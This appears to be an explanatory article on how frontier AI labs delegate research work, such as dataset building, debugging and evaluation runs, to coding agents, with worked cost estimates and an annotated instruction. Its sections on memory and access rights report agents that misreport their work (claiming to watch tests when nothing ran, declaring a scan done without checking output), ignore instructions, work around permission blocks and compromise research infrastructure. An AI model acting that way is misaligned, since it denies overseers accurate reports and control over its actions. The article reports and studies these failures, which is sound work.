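# Using AI agents for research tasks inside frontier AI labs: datasets, debugging and evaluation runs

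## What research work labs give to coding agents

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Research at these companies is largely software work. People assemble data, write programs that train and test models, monitor those programs as they run on large clusters of chips, fix them when they fail, and interpret the results. Since 2025, researchers have given more and more of this work to coding agents, which are language models that read files, write and run code, check the results and continue until they judge the task done.

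The practice matters outside the labs too, because a system that could do all of this work could design and build its own successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point, because people there still choose the problems and judge the results.

### One improvement, from idea to decision

Suppose a researcher wants a model to stop making up answers when a document supplied by the user does not contain them. She builds a dataset of 5,000 questions, each with a document, and deletes the passage that holds the answer from half of the documents. For those questions, the right response is to admit that the answer is missing. She also records where every item came from and which model, code and settings produced it.

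Next she writes code that mixes the new items into the training data. Then she starts a training run on a small model. Every few hundred steps the run saves a copy of the model, called a snapshot, so she can compare early versions with the final one.

The next step is an evaluation run, which is one execution of a set of test tasks on a model, together with its settings, transcripts and scores. Her test set has 400 questions that the model did not see in training, 200 with an answer in the document and 200 without. The harness is the software that gives the model these questions and any tools, records what it does and collects the scores. A grader decides whether each answer counts as a success. Here the grader is another language model, but it can also be a program or a person. Before training, the model admitted that the answer was missing for 80 of the 200 questions without one. After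 training, it did so for 156, but it also declined to answer 22 of the 200 questions that it could have answered, up from 6.

She can't explain those 22 from the scores, so she opens the transcripts, which are the full records of each run's messages, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. In nine of them, the harness had cut off a long document before the passage with the answer. The model was right about the text it was given, and the fault was in the harness. In the other thirteen, the model really was too cautious.

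Fewer unanswerable items in the training data might help, so she tries eight mixtures in a screening run. This is a short run that uses little compute and covers many variants or test items, to choose which ones to test more fully. She tests each mixture on 50 questions and the best two on all 400. Somebody then has to decide whether to use the change in training the lab's next main model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same chain at full scale. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build infrastructure to test it on large models, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole chain, so writing code faster may not speed up research.

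### What the agent does

A researcher who works with a chatbot asks a question, copies the code from the reply into an editor, runs it, and pastes any error message back. An agent runs the code itself and decides which steps to take. Given the instruction "find out why the model refuses 22 questions that it could answer", it might open the results file and write a script to extract the 22 transcripts. If the script fails because a column has a different name, the agent can correct it and run it again. It might then read the transcripts, compare the lengths of the documents, and report the nine documents that the harness cut short.

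This whole exchange, from the first instruction to the last reply, is a session. In an intervention, a person corrects, redirects or takes over from the agent during the task. The researcher might have intervened here if the agent had blamed the grader without looking at the documents. For larger jobs, the main agent can start subagents, which are separate agents that each do part of the task and report back to it. For example, four subagents could each read 100 of the 400 transcripts. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts how many agents a researcher is running at once.

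Anthropic tests a simplified version of this loop before each model release. Staff give Claude, the company's model, code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Anthropic reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The test favors agents in one respect, because a person has already set the goal and the measure of success, whereas in the invented case above it took some work to find out what the number meant.

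The move from chatbots to agents took about three years. Until 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote code much as people at other technology companies did. Then they began asking chatbots for short snippets, which they copied into their text editors. Agents started to write and edit files directly when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Usage data that Anthropic (2025) analyzed that August showed that Claude Code was completing about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. By mid-2026, agents ran code on their own and delegated hours of work to other agents.

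### The six phases, and where the tokens go

Identifying which research tasks agents have taken over requires a list of those tasks. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists is too coarse. One listed task, analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, covers nearly everything a lab does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks grouped into six phases. Epoch AI drew up the list from a literature review and brainstorming.

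| Phase | What it covers | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on or continue, where resources go | picking made-up answers as the problem; approving the change |
| Design | research ideas, engineering specifications | the plan to delete answers from half of the documents |
| Build | code and datasets | the 5,000 items and the code that mixes them in |
| Run | training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | training the small model; putting the 400 questions to it |
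| Analyze | experiments, models, deployment, outside work | reading the 22 transcripts |
| Communicate | findings, feedback, status, decisions | telling the team about the result |

Each phase has subcategories, and "Run" has three: monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping user-facing models reliable. Monitoring means watching a run in progress, catching problems as they appear, and getting the run back on course. Epoch AI decided against sorting the tasks by stage of model development, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear in every stage.

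Epoch AI also rated every task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, a person directs the work and the AI assists; at 3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction; at 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves; at 5, it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are the staff's judgment, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective. Anthropic used the same term in September 2026, when it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

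OpenAI used the six phases to classify its own records of the tokens (words or parts of words, the unit in which labs count model use) that coding agents in its research organization wrote between January and August 2026. In January, research and infrastructure code dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

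Some of the growth in technical help seems to have come at the expense of human helpers. OpenAI reports fewer posts in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for support, and falling attendance at the office hours that several teams held for troubleshooting. One team has stopped holding them. (The story had grown a little by the time it reached the press: Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, has several teams stopping.)

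The small share of tokens that went to planning does not by itself establish that agents have little influence on plans, because a token count only measures how much text agents produce. An agent that watches a training run overnight and logs its state every few minutes writes a great deal, while a choice between two projects can fit in a paragraph. Still, Anthropic's staff described a similar boundary in the company's August 2025 survey and interviews. They kept strategy for themselves, along with design decisions that depend on "taste" or on knowing the organization, and used Claude most often for fixing errors and understanding code. They also said the boundary kept moving, and there is some support for this in Claude Code use, where the share for designing and planning code rose from 1% to 10% in six months. Planning code is a more modest task than deciding what a lab should study, but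 the increase is a step in that direction.

### The "research intern"

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. On September 6, 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had one. It uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research work while people direct it, including jobs that would keep a trained person busy for a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Kahn, that system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

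The definition sets a lower bar than the word "intern" may suggest. Somebody else defines the task and directs the work, so the "decide" phase and much of "design" fall outside it, and OpenAI states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The objection is fair, and the published evidence does not fully answer it. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention, and those tasks are well short of a few days' work. Still, a system that needs occasional correction can meet a definition that includes human direction, and OpenAI's claim to have a capable assistant is plausible.

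### Google DeepMind and Meta

Detailed accounts come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in November 2026 that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors and that Google would keep human oversight of the process (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He did not say how large the effect was or fully describe the training process (unwire.hk, 2026, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*).

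*Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu said on the lab's podcast that agents control part of its computing budget and run experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab has not disclosed how large that part is. *Can AI Go Rogue?* (SuanNi) summarizes company reports in which Google lists data generation, evaluation frameworks, algorithms and core infrastructure code among its internal uses of AI. If these second-hand accounts are accurate, Google uses AI for a range of work similar to OpenAI's, but the accounts don't specify how much of each task the agents do.

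Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave non-public information about their internal use of AI to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

### Where the evidence comes from

The labs' posts draw on logs of agents' daily work that no outsider has, but the companies choose what to count. OpenAI counts any member of its research organization as a "researcher," including people who manage projects, and its usage figures cover most but not all of its tools. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use AI systems to decide whether a session succeeded, so part of the evidence on agents depends on the judgment of other models. How candid a post is about its limits varies with its purpose. *When AI builds itself* warns that its count of lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, whereas a July 2025 showcase by Anthropic for Claude Code customers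 describes data scientists building whole applications to visualize model performance in a language they do not know well, and reports no failures. Such a page is good evidence that people tried something, but not of how often it works.

A lab publishes a system card with a new model, describing its tests and risks, and some labs also publish periodic risk reports. These documents make more formal claims, which outsiders can later hold against the lab, but the public versions leave out confidential material. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The public statement was not false, but it would have left readers more certain than the company was. METR read the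 private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Staff surveys can capture information that logs miss, such as which tasks people refuse to hand over and why. Anthropic's August 2025 survey had 132 respondents and 53 interviews, enough to map habits. People's estimates of their own speed are less reliable. Anthropic cites earlier work by METR in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them. In its review of a later Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) recommended that the company change the framing of its surveys, ask more people and offer finer response options. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave even less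 weight to informal polls on Slack, the workplace chat service, because people answer them with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Independent studies inside a lab are rare. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on interviews with staff and eleven weeks of access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that Claude works mainly as a research assistant and that people remain in control, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. This agrees with what the labs report about themselves, but carries more weight because it comes from outsiders. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found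 most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped competitors go faster.

Controlled experiments outside the labs avoid the labs' secrecy, since researchers can compare work done with and without AI and publish everything. But these experiments have begun to miss some relevant tasks. When METR (2026) surveyed the software developers in its own experiment, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Agents probably help most on those tasks, so METR treats its estimate of the benefit as a likely lower bound.

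## Choosing a task and writing the instructions

Before handing a task to an agent, a researcher has to estimate how likely the agent is to get it right and how much work it will take to check. Anthropic's test in which Claude speeds up a small training program is about as well suited to an agent as research work gets. The goal is a single number, the correctness checks already exist, the agent can time each attempt, and everything it needs is in the code it receives.

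An agent without a stated goal will settle on one, which may be easier than what the researcher had in mind. If the result is easy to check, the agent can correct its own work and the researcher can confirm the result without redoing the job. Faster feedback gives the agent more attempts. If a test takes one minute, the agent can try fifty fixes in an hour, but if a change only shows its effect after two days of training, the agent gets very few tries and each mistake wastes computing power. Hidden dependencies are facts that the work relies on but no file records, such as an agreement to leave a dataset alone until another team has finished with it. A colleague would probably know about the agreement, or know whom to ask.

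In the invented case, the researcher's model learned to report when a document lacks the answer. Converting her 5,000 training items to a new file format is a good task for an agent, because a short script can confirm that all 5,000 are there with their text intact. Deciding whether the gain is worth the extra refusals is a poor one, because the decision can be checked only by somebody's judgment. Other tasks fall in between, because she can build a check for them. If she wants an agent to sort 10,000 transcripts by type of error, she can sort 50 of them herself and see how often the agent's labels match hers.

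An open-ended task can still meet these conditions. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Anyone could check the result by seeing whether a job crashed, even though nobody could have specified the method beforehand.

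An easy check is useful only if passing it means the researcher got what she wanted. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People supplied the score, which was easy to compute but measured something narrower than the project's aim. It ran from the weak supervisor's own performance up to that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

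### How often agents succeed

Anthropic sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. In open-ended sessions, the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded in 76% of these in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic warns that changes in the mix of work can move the rate in the short term.

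OpenAI measures a task's difficulty by the estimated time a person would need to do it. An AI agent classifies the sessions, and OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome it can't establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. In the same data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

The companies count different things, so these figures don't necessarily conflict. Suppose an agent makes a wrong assumption, the researcher corrects it in one sentence, and the agent then finishes the job. OpenAI would record a success with one intervention, but the session would not be a success under Anthropic's definition. OpenAI's "over half" also leaves out the tasks that failed, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

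Even with better definitions, a model used as a judge can be misled, because it works from a transcript and much of that transcript is the agent's own account of what it did. If the agent reports a wrong number and the user believes it, nobody corrects it, and the session can look like a success. A judge from the same model family may also miss the mistakes that the agent missed. OpenAI's restriction to known outcomes reduces the first problem, but it probably also excludes much of the exploratory work, where success is hardest to establish.

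Anthropic checked one of its judges for bias in a different test. For 129 moments in research sessions where the researcher had gone off course, it asked models to suggest the next step. Claude, which could see how each session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. In April 2026 the best model won 64% of these comparisons. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the judge doesn't favor models automatically. But the check only covers choosing between two suggestions when the outcome is known, which is easier than spotting a false claim in a finished session.

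The definition of success can matter more than the judge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 Claude Code users. Its loosest measure counts sessions that succeeded at least partly, while its strictest also requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. Among users with at least an intermediate grasp of their task, 91% to 92% of sessions met the loose standard and 28% to 33% met the strict one. These users come from many occupations, so the rates are weak evidence about frontier labs, but the gap is a good reason to check what a success rate counts before relying on it.

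### What it costs to delegate

Even with a good estimate of the failure rate, a researcher needs to know how high a rate she can accept. Suppose a job would take her 6 hours by hand. Writing the instructions takes half an hour and checking the result takes 1 hour. If the result is wrong, which happens 30% of the time, she does the whole job herself. Her expected time is

0.5 + 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.3 hours.

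Delegating saves her 2.7 hours on average. She breaks even when the expected time equals the 6 hours of doing it by hand:

1.5 + 6*p* = 6, so *p* = 0.75.

The agent can therefore fail almost three times in four before she would have been better off working alone. This threshold depends heavily on the length of the job. With the same hour and a half spent on instructions and checking, a 2-hour job breaks even at a 25% failure rate, and a 1-hour job is never worth delegating.

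Interventions add less to the expected time than failures do. If half the jobs need one correction that takes her half an hour, the expected time rises by a quarter of an hour, to 3.55 hours. This estimate leaves out the price of running the model and the benefit of doing something else while the agent works.

The example so far assumes that she catches every failure. Suppose instead that she catches only some, and each one she misses wastes 40 hours because colleagues build a week of work on a wrong result. The job still takes 6 hours by hand, and the agent still fails 30% of the time.

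| Failures caught | Hours she spends on the job | Expected hours including missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| all | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 8.4 |

The middle column falls as the check gets worse, because she redoes fewer jobs. A researcher who tracked only her own hours would conclude that delegation was improving, even though the total had risen above the 6 hours she would need to do the work herself. If a second hour of checking raised the share of failures caught from 50% to 80%, the total would fall from 8.4 hours to 6.3.

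A fair comparison also includes the errors people make by hand. If she would make an unnoticed mistake in 3% of such jobs, doing the work herself takes an average of 7.2 hours instead of 6, counting the time lost to mistakes. Delegating then takes less time than that if she catches 80% of the agent's failures, but more if she catches only half. All these inputs are invented, and 40 hours could be far too low for a mistake in the training data of a lab's main model. But how well she checks the agent's work can matter as much as how often it fails, and published success rates don't measure the quality of that check.

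### An instruction, line by line

Good instructions settle the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done. They leave the agent most of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In the 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

Users with more expertise in their task got more out of each instruction. Claude took about 12 actions per message from an expert, compared with 5 for a novice, and novices met the strict standard of success in only 15% of sessions. The pattern held when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and a similar estimated value. The classifier judged expertise partly by how precisely users framed their directions and what they asked Claude to verify. The finding is therefore relevant to writing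 instructions, but it is slightly circular, because asking for tests can raise a user's expertise rating and also produce the hard evidence that the strict standard requires.

The invented case can supply a task. The researcher knows that the harness had cut off the document in nine of the 22 answerable questions that her trained model declined. She doesn't know how many of the other 178 answerable questions had the same fault, or whether it also explains the six refusals before training. She needs to know both to tell how much more cautious the training made the model. Her instruction starts with the question:

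> For how many of the 200 answerable test questions did the harness cut off the document before the passage with the answer? Of the rest, how many did the model decline before training, and how many after? I will use this to decide whether to change the training data.

The answer is three numbers, so the agent can't satisfy the request with a general discussion of truncated documents. The last sentence gives the purpose, so if the agent discovers that the two runs used different harness settings, it has some basis for recognizing that the comparison may not be valid, even though nobody mentioned settings.

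> The results are in `runs/before` and `runs/after`, and the complete documents are in `testset/v3`. Ignore `runs/old`, which used a different harness.

This line states a dependency that would otherwise be hidden. An agent that searches for result files will find all three folders, and the third may contain no sign that it is out of date.

> The work is done when your script counts 22 refusals in `runs/after`, marks all six documents in `known_cut.csv` as cut, and marks none of the thirteen in `known_complete.csv`.

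This is the acceptance test, which she sets before the work starts and which the result must pass to count as done. She can write it because she has already read those 22 transcripts. The agent can run it after every change to get fast feedback. She lists only six of the nine cut documents and withholds the other three, because a script that simply hard-coded the list would pass the stated test but miss those three.

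> Do not edit the harness, the grader, the test questions or anything in `runs`. Write new files only in `analysis/cuts`. Do not start a new evaluation run.

An agent that finds a fault in the harness may well try to fix it. That is usually helpful, but here it would destroy the evidence, because she wants to know how the faulty harness affected results she already has. Changing the grader or the questions would be worse, since that could change the scores even if the model stayed the same.

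> Stop and ask me if you can't reproduce the 22 refusals, if a transcript lacks the text that the model received, or if you lack permission for something you need. Stop after two hours in any case.

Each condition describes a situation where the agent could continue only by guessing or exceeding its instructions. If a text were missing, for example, the agent might assume that the harness cut that document at the same length as the others. The assumption might be right, but she should be the one to make it. The time limit covers problems that she did not foresee.

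> Report the three numbers in one table. Also list the questions you marked as cut, the command that rebuilds the table, and anything you assumed or did not check.

She can use the list to find and inspect a few documents, and she or a colleague can use the command to repeat the count next month. Agents sometimes skip checks without mentioning it, so explicitly asking what was left unchecked is useful, though it doesn't guarantee an honest answer. Writing these instructions could easily take the half hour in the calculation above. Most of that time goes into finding the right folders and known cases, which she would also need to do the job by hand.

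### Standing instructions, memory and corrections that don't last

Some of these lines would be the same for every task, such as the rule against editing the grader. The researcher can put them in a standing instruction file (CLAUDE.md in Claude Code), which the agent reads at the start of each session. The agent can also write notes in memory files, so that it can use what it learned in later sessions. The model receives both kinds of file as text, alongside the task and the conversation. They don't retrain the model or force it to comply.

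Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes several lapses by the model, taken from problems that people flagged by hand in about 5,600 sessions of its use. Anthropic chose them as examples of the model falling short of a competent researcher, so they illustrate kinds of failure but not how often each occurs.

In one of these sessions, a user was changing the system that determines which customers can use which models. Claude kept proposing an existing function with a promising name. The user pointed out that the function only interprets a list of permissions that somebody has already assembled, and told Claude to read the source code. Claude read it and agreed. About forty turns later, the user explained that the unsolved part of the problem was how to assemble that list. Claude offered the function again, in sample code, a diagram and its explanation. After another objection,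 Claude conceded that the function solved nothing, but it used the function as a reference point again on its next turn.

The user had done everything one would do with a colleague, including explaining why the idea was wrong. This may have failed because the function stayed in the conversation and every apology and explanation mentioned it again, though Anthropic does not test this explanation. Whether or not this is the cause, the researcher can put the correction into the acceptance test, for example by requiring the code to start without a ready-made list. The researcher can also open a new session with a corrected instruction, so that the old proposal is no longer in the conversation.

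In another session, which lasted three days, the user wanted to test a change to billing code by running a scan and checking the arithmetic in the billing record it produced. Getting the scan to run took a long time because login credentials had expired, servers returned errors and the software would not build. At turn 958, Claude was still offering to run the scan and capture the billing output. But at turn 1082, it reported that the scan had completed successfully and asked whether the user needed anything else, without having looked at the billing output. The user had to explain again what the test was for.

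Here the original request was clear enough, but by the end the agent treated the obstacle it had worked on longest as the goal. "Run the scan" is a poor acceptance test because a scan can finish without errors while the bill is wrong. A better test would require the agent to quote the billing line and show the sum. In a long session, it also helps to have the agent reread the acceptance test before it reports, although it can skip that step too.

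Memory files are not a reliable remedy, because they have the same weakness. Another Opus 4.8 user asked Claude to watch several proposed code changes and repair any that failed their automatic tests. Claude repeatedly claimed to be watching when nothing was running. After the second correction, it wrote itself a rule for doing the job properly, then broke the rule several times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which the agent didn't consult its notes in time. It built a new screenshot tool that risked seizing control of the user's browser during a video meeting, and only later found a note describing the user's preferred method, which then captured everything in a single run.

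Anthropic has released several models since, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. Later models may make these particular mistakes less often. But in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still described that model as far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. For now, an important rule needs to be backed by something stronger than a note.

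### Access rights

The stronger measure is to limit what the agent can do. In the example, the researcher can give it read-only access to the harness, the grader, the test questions and the results, and let it write only to the folder for the new analysis. The agent doesn't need to start evaluation runs, so it shouldn't have permission to. The instruction not to edit anything then explains these limits, and the agent can't change the read-only files even if it fails to follow the instruction.

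Agents don't always accept such limits. For the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic examined 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly finished version of the model, using Claude to search the transcripts for problems that a competent employee would avoid. In 9 uses, or about 1%, the agent worked around a block instead of stopping. In another 4, it ignored an explicit instruction, a format rule or a required step. Many of the 886 uses probably involved no block, so the rate among those that did, which Anthropic does not report, could be much higher than 1%.

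Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a much smaller figure. Monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around safety or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, a rate Anthropic calls comparable to that of Mythos 5. A long session contains hundreds or thousands of completions (single outputs from the model), so the same behavior can look a hundred times rarer when the count is per completion than when it is per session. The monitoring also covers a narrower set of actions. Anthropic reports that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. That is somewhat reassuring about motive, but an agent trying to finish its task can still damage an experiment.

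In one of the nine cases, the agent was following a note it had saved earlier in its memory file, which recommended the access workaround as standard practice. A permission check stopped it. Researchers should therefore read their agents' memory files from time to time and delete bad advice, but treat the permission check as the real safeguard.

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with significant new restrictions. The amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Limiting an agent's access for a single task takes much less work, since the researcher only has to decide which folders the agent may write to.

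## Building datasets and test sets with agents

Limiting an agent's write access to one folder doesn't prevent it from filling that folder with bad data. Faulty code often crashes, but a wrong label triggers no error message in training, and the damage may appear weeks later as an unexplained score. A researcher who gives dataset work to an agent therefore needs a check at each of nine steps: defining the item and its label, collecting or generating the items, labeling them, removing duplicates, checking for overlap with training data, splitting the data, recording each item's provenance (its origin and how it was made), auditing a sample, and freezing a version.

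### Defining the item and its label

In the invented case, each item is a question with a document, and the label records whether the document contains the answer. The right label can be unclear, as when a lease gives a start date and a length and the question is about the end date. If the researcher labels the answer as missing, she trains the model to refuse simple arithmetic. An agent can't settle this for her, because the choice depends on what she wants the model to do.

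Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a test item. It also recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a known answer that passes all the graders, to prove that the task can be solved. An audit of the public test Terminal-Bench showed that an agent could do everything right and still fail if a task asked for a script without saying where to save it and the grader looked in one particular place. When a frontier model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, Anthropic advises first suspecting a flaw in the task.

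Agents can help find such gaps early. The researcher can give her draft definition and the same 50 documents to two agents, then read only the documents they label differently and add her ruling on each to the definition. Two copies of one model may both interpret the definition in a way she would reject, so she should also label 20 of the documents herself.

She also decides how to balance the set. Anthropic advises including both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it should not. In her own test, the extra refusals appeared only in the answerable half, so with unanswerable questions alone the result would have looked like pure improvement.

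### Collecting existing records

Many datasets start with a database query, which typically fails by leaving out records. The clearest measurements of this failure involve NCBI Virus, a public web portal for viral genetic sequences that researchers use to track outbreaks and design diagnostic tests. For *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 requests for sequences and found the correct number of sequences for each by searching the portal by hand. They then gave each request to each of six AI systems three times.

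*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes a request for Ebola sequences from human patients in Africa, collected between January 1 and June 20, 2014, with limits on length and quality. The correct count was 266. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, returned 106 sequences in one run, 15 in another and 5 in a third, all from the same prompt.

The researchers used each set to estimate the date of the common ancestor of the outbreak's viruses. The manually collected set gave January 2014. One of the two small sets gave 1922, which a virologist would immediately reject. The set of 106, the fullest of the three, lacked the sequences from Guinea and gave April 2014. This set was the most likely to mislead someone because its date was wrong but believable.

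Newer models did much better. The table gives the share of runs in which the count matched exactly, first with each system working alone and then with gget virus, a program the team wrote to fetch and filter the records the same way every time. Biomni and Edison Analysis are agents built for scientific research.

| System | Working alone | With the retrieval program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
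| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

The Ebola case therefore doesn't represent how the best agents perform now, but their remaining errors are harder to notice. Nasri and colleagues measured how well the three counts for a request agreed, using 1/(1 + *σ*/*μ*), where *μ* is the mean of the counts and *σ* their standard deviation. Three identical counts score 1, and the Ebola counts score below 0.5. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.00 after rounding, although about 9% of its counts were wrong. Running a request twice would show that there was a problem with Sonnet 4's counts, but GPT-5.5 usually repeated its wrong answer.

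Most of the errors came from the way the data are stored. Programs can't use all of the portal's filters, so an agent has to download records in batches of up to 1,000 and do some of the filtering itself. The count is too low if the download stops partway, and it can be too high if the agent applies a filter wrongly. Accuracy fell sharply once a request combined more than three or four filters. Some records were also hard to recognize. Three influenza sequences from Korea matched one request, but their location field was empty, their region field read "Asia", and the word "Korea" appeared only in the name of the virus.

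The retrieval program handles these cases, and agents caused most of the remaining errors. Some introduced mistakes by filtering the program's correct output again. GPT-5.2-pro ignored the instruction to use the program in 25 of its 360 runs.

There are reasons to discount the near-perfect scores in the last column somewhat. The systems reported only a count, so a system could reach the right number with some wrong records. The expected counts came from the portal, and the team designed its program to reproduce the portal's filters, so the scores measure agreement with the portal. One author works at Anthropic, and Anthropic and OpenAI provided the tokens for the tests, according to HPI, the German institute where the project's coordinator works. These points weaken the case for the program more than they weaken the finding about agents working alone, because the Guinea sequences were missing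 by any standard.

A lab's own store of documents or transcripts can cause the same trouble if searches return results in pages and the meaning of a field has changed over time. The researcher can have an agent write a retrieval script once, test it, and tell later agents to call it with the dates and filters they need. She can then compare the total with a count obtained another way and check that the results include 20 records she already knows. Luebbert expects that agents may soon manage messy databases without such help, but argues that improvising a method each time would still be slow, expensive and hard to audit.

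### Generating new items

When no suitable items exist, agents can make them. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned 51 published AI papers into 461 research tasks. Each task gives an agent a research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The agent has to rebuild the experiment, run it and draw a conclusion.

A language model first extracts the question, method and expected result from the paper. An agent then searches the code for the scripts that produced that result. A program runs those scripts in a clean environment and compares the output with the paper. If the run fails, the agent tries other scripts. Finally, a person compares the finished task with the paper.

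Early versions of the pipeline produced tasks with errors that are easy to miss on a quick read. Some tasks named a source file that did not exist. Others told the agent to use a script that the pipeline had hidden, or to analyze a table in a paper that the agent wasn't allowed to open. One question gave away its answer by asking whether a method could achieve "around 34.64% lower" computing cost than a rival. The team checked tasks manually and fixed the pipeline each time they found a new type of error.

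Human work fell from about two hours per paper to about 20 minutes, and model use cost roughly $60 per paper. The two hours included repairing the pipeline, so building the tasks by hand would have taken less time than that. Each paper had nine tasks on average, which leaves just over two minutes of human work per task. That is enough to compare a task with its source but not to rerun anything, so the quality of the set depends heavily on the automatic run.

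That safeguard isn't available for items about how a model behaves in conversation, since no script can confirm that a reply was flattering. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool for this kind of test. The researcher supplies a description of a behavior, such as resisting shutdown, and optionally some example transcripts. One model call interprets the description and works out how the behavior might appear, and another writes detailed scenarios. An agent then plays the user and any tools in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appeared. The main metric is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The team built tests of four behaviors with the tool, ran them on 16 models, and reports that conceiving, refining and generating the tests took only a few days.

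Nobody knows the true rate of these behaviors, so the team validated the tool indirectly. They used hidden instructions to give ten models one odd trait each, then compared each altered model with its normal version across 50 conversations. The scores clearly separated the two for nine traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the transcripts showed that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

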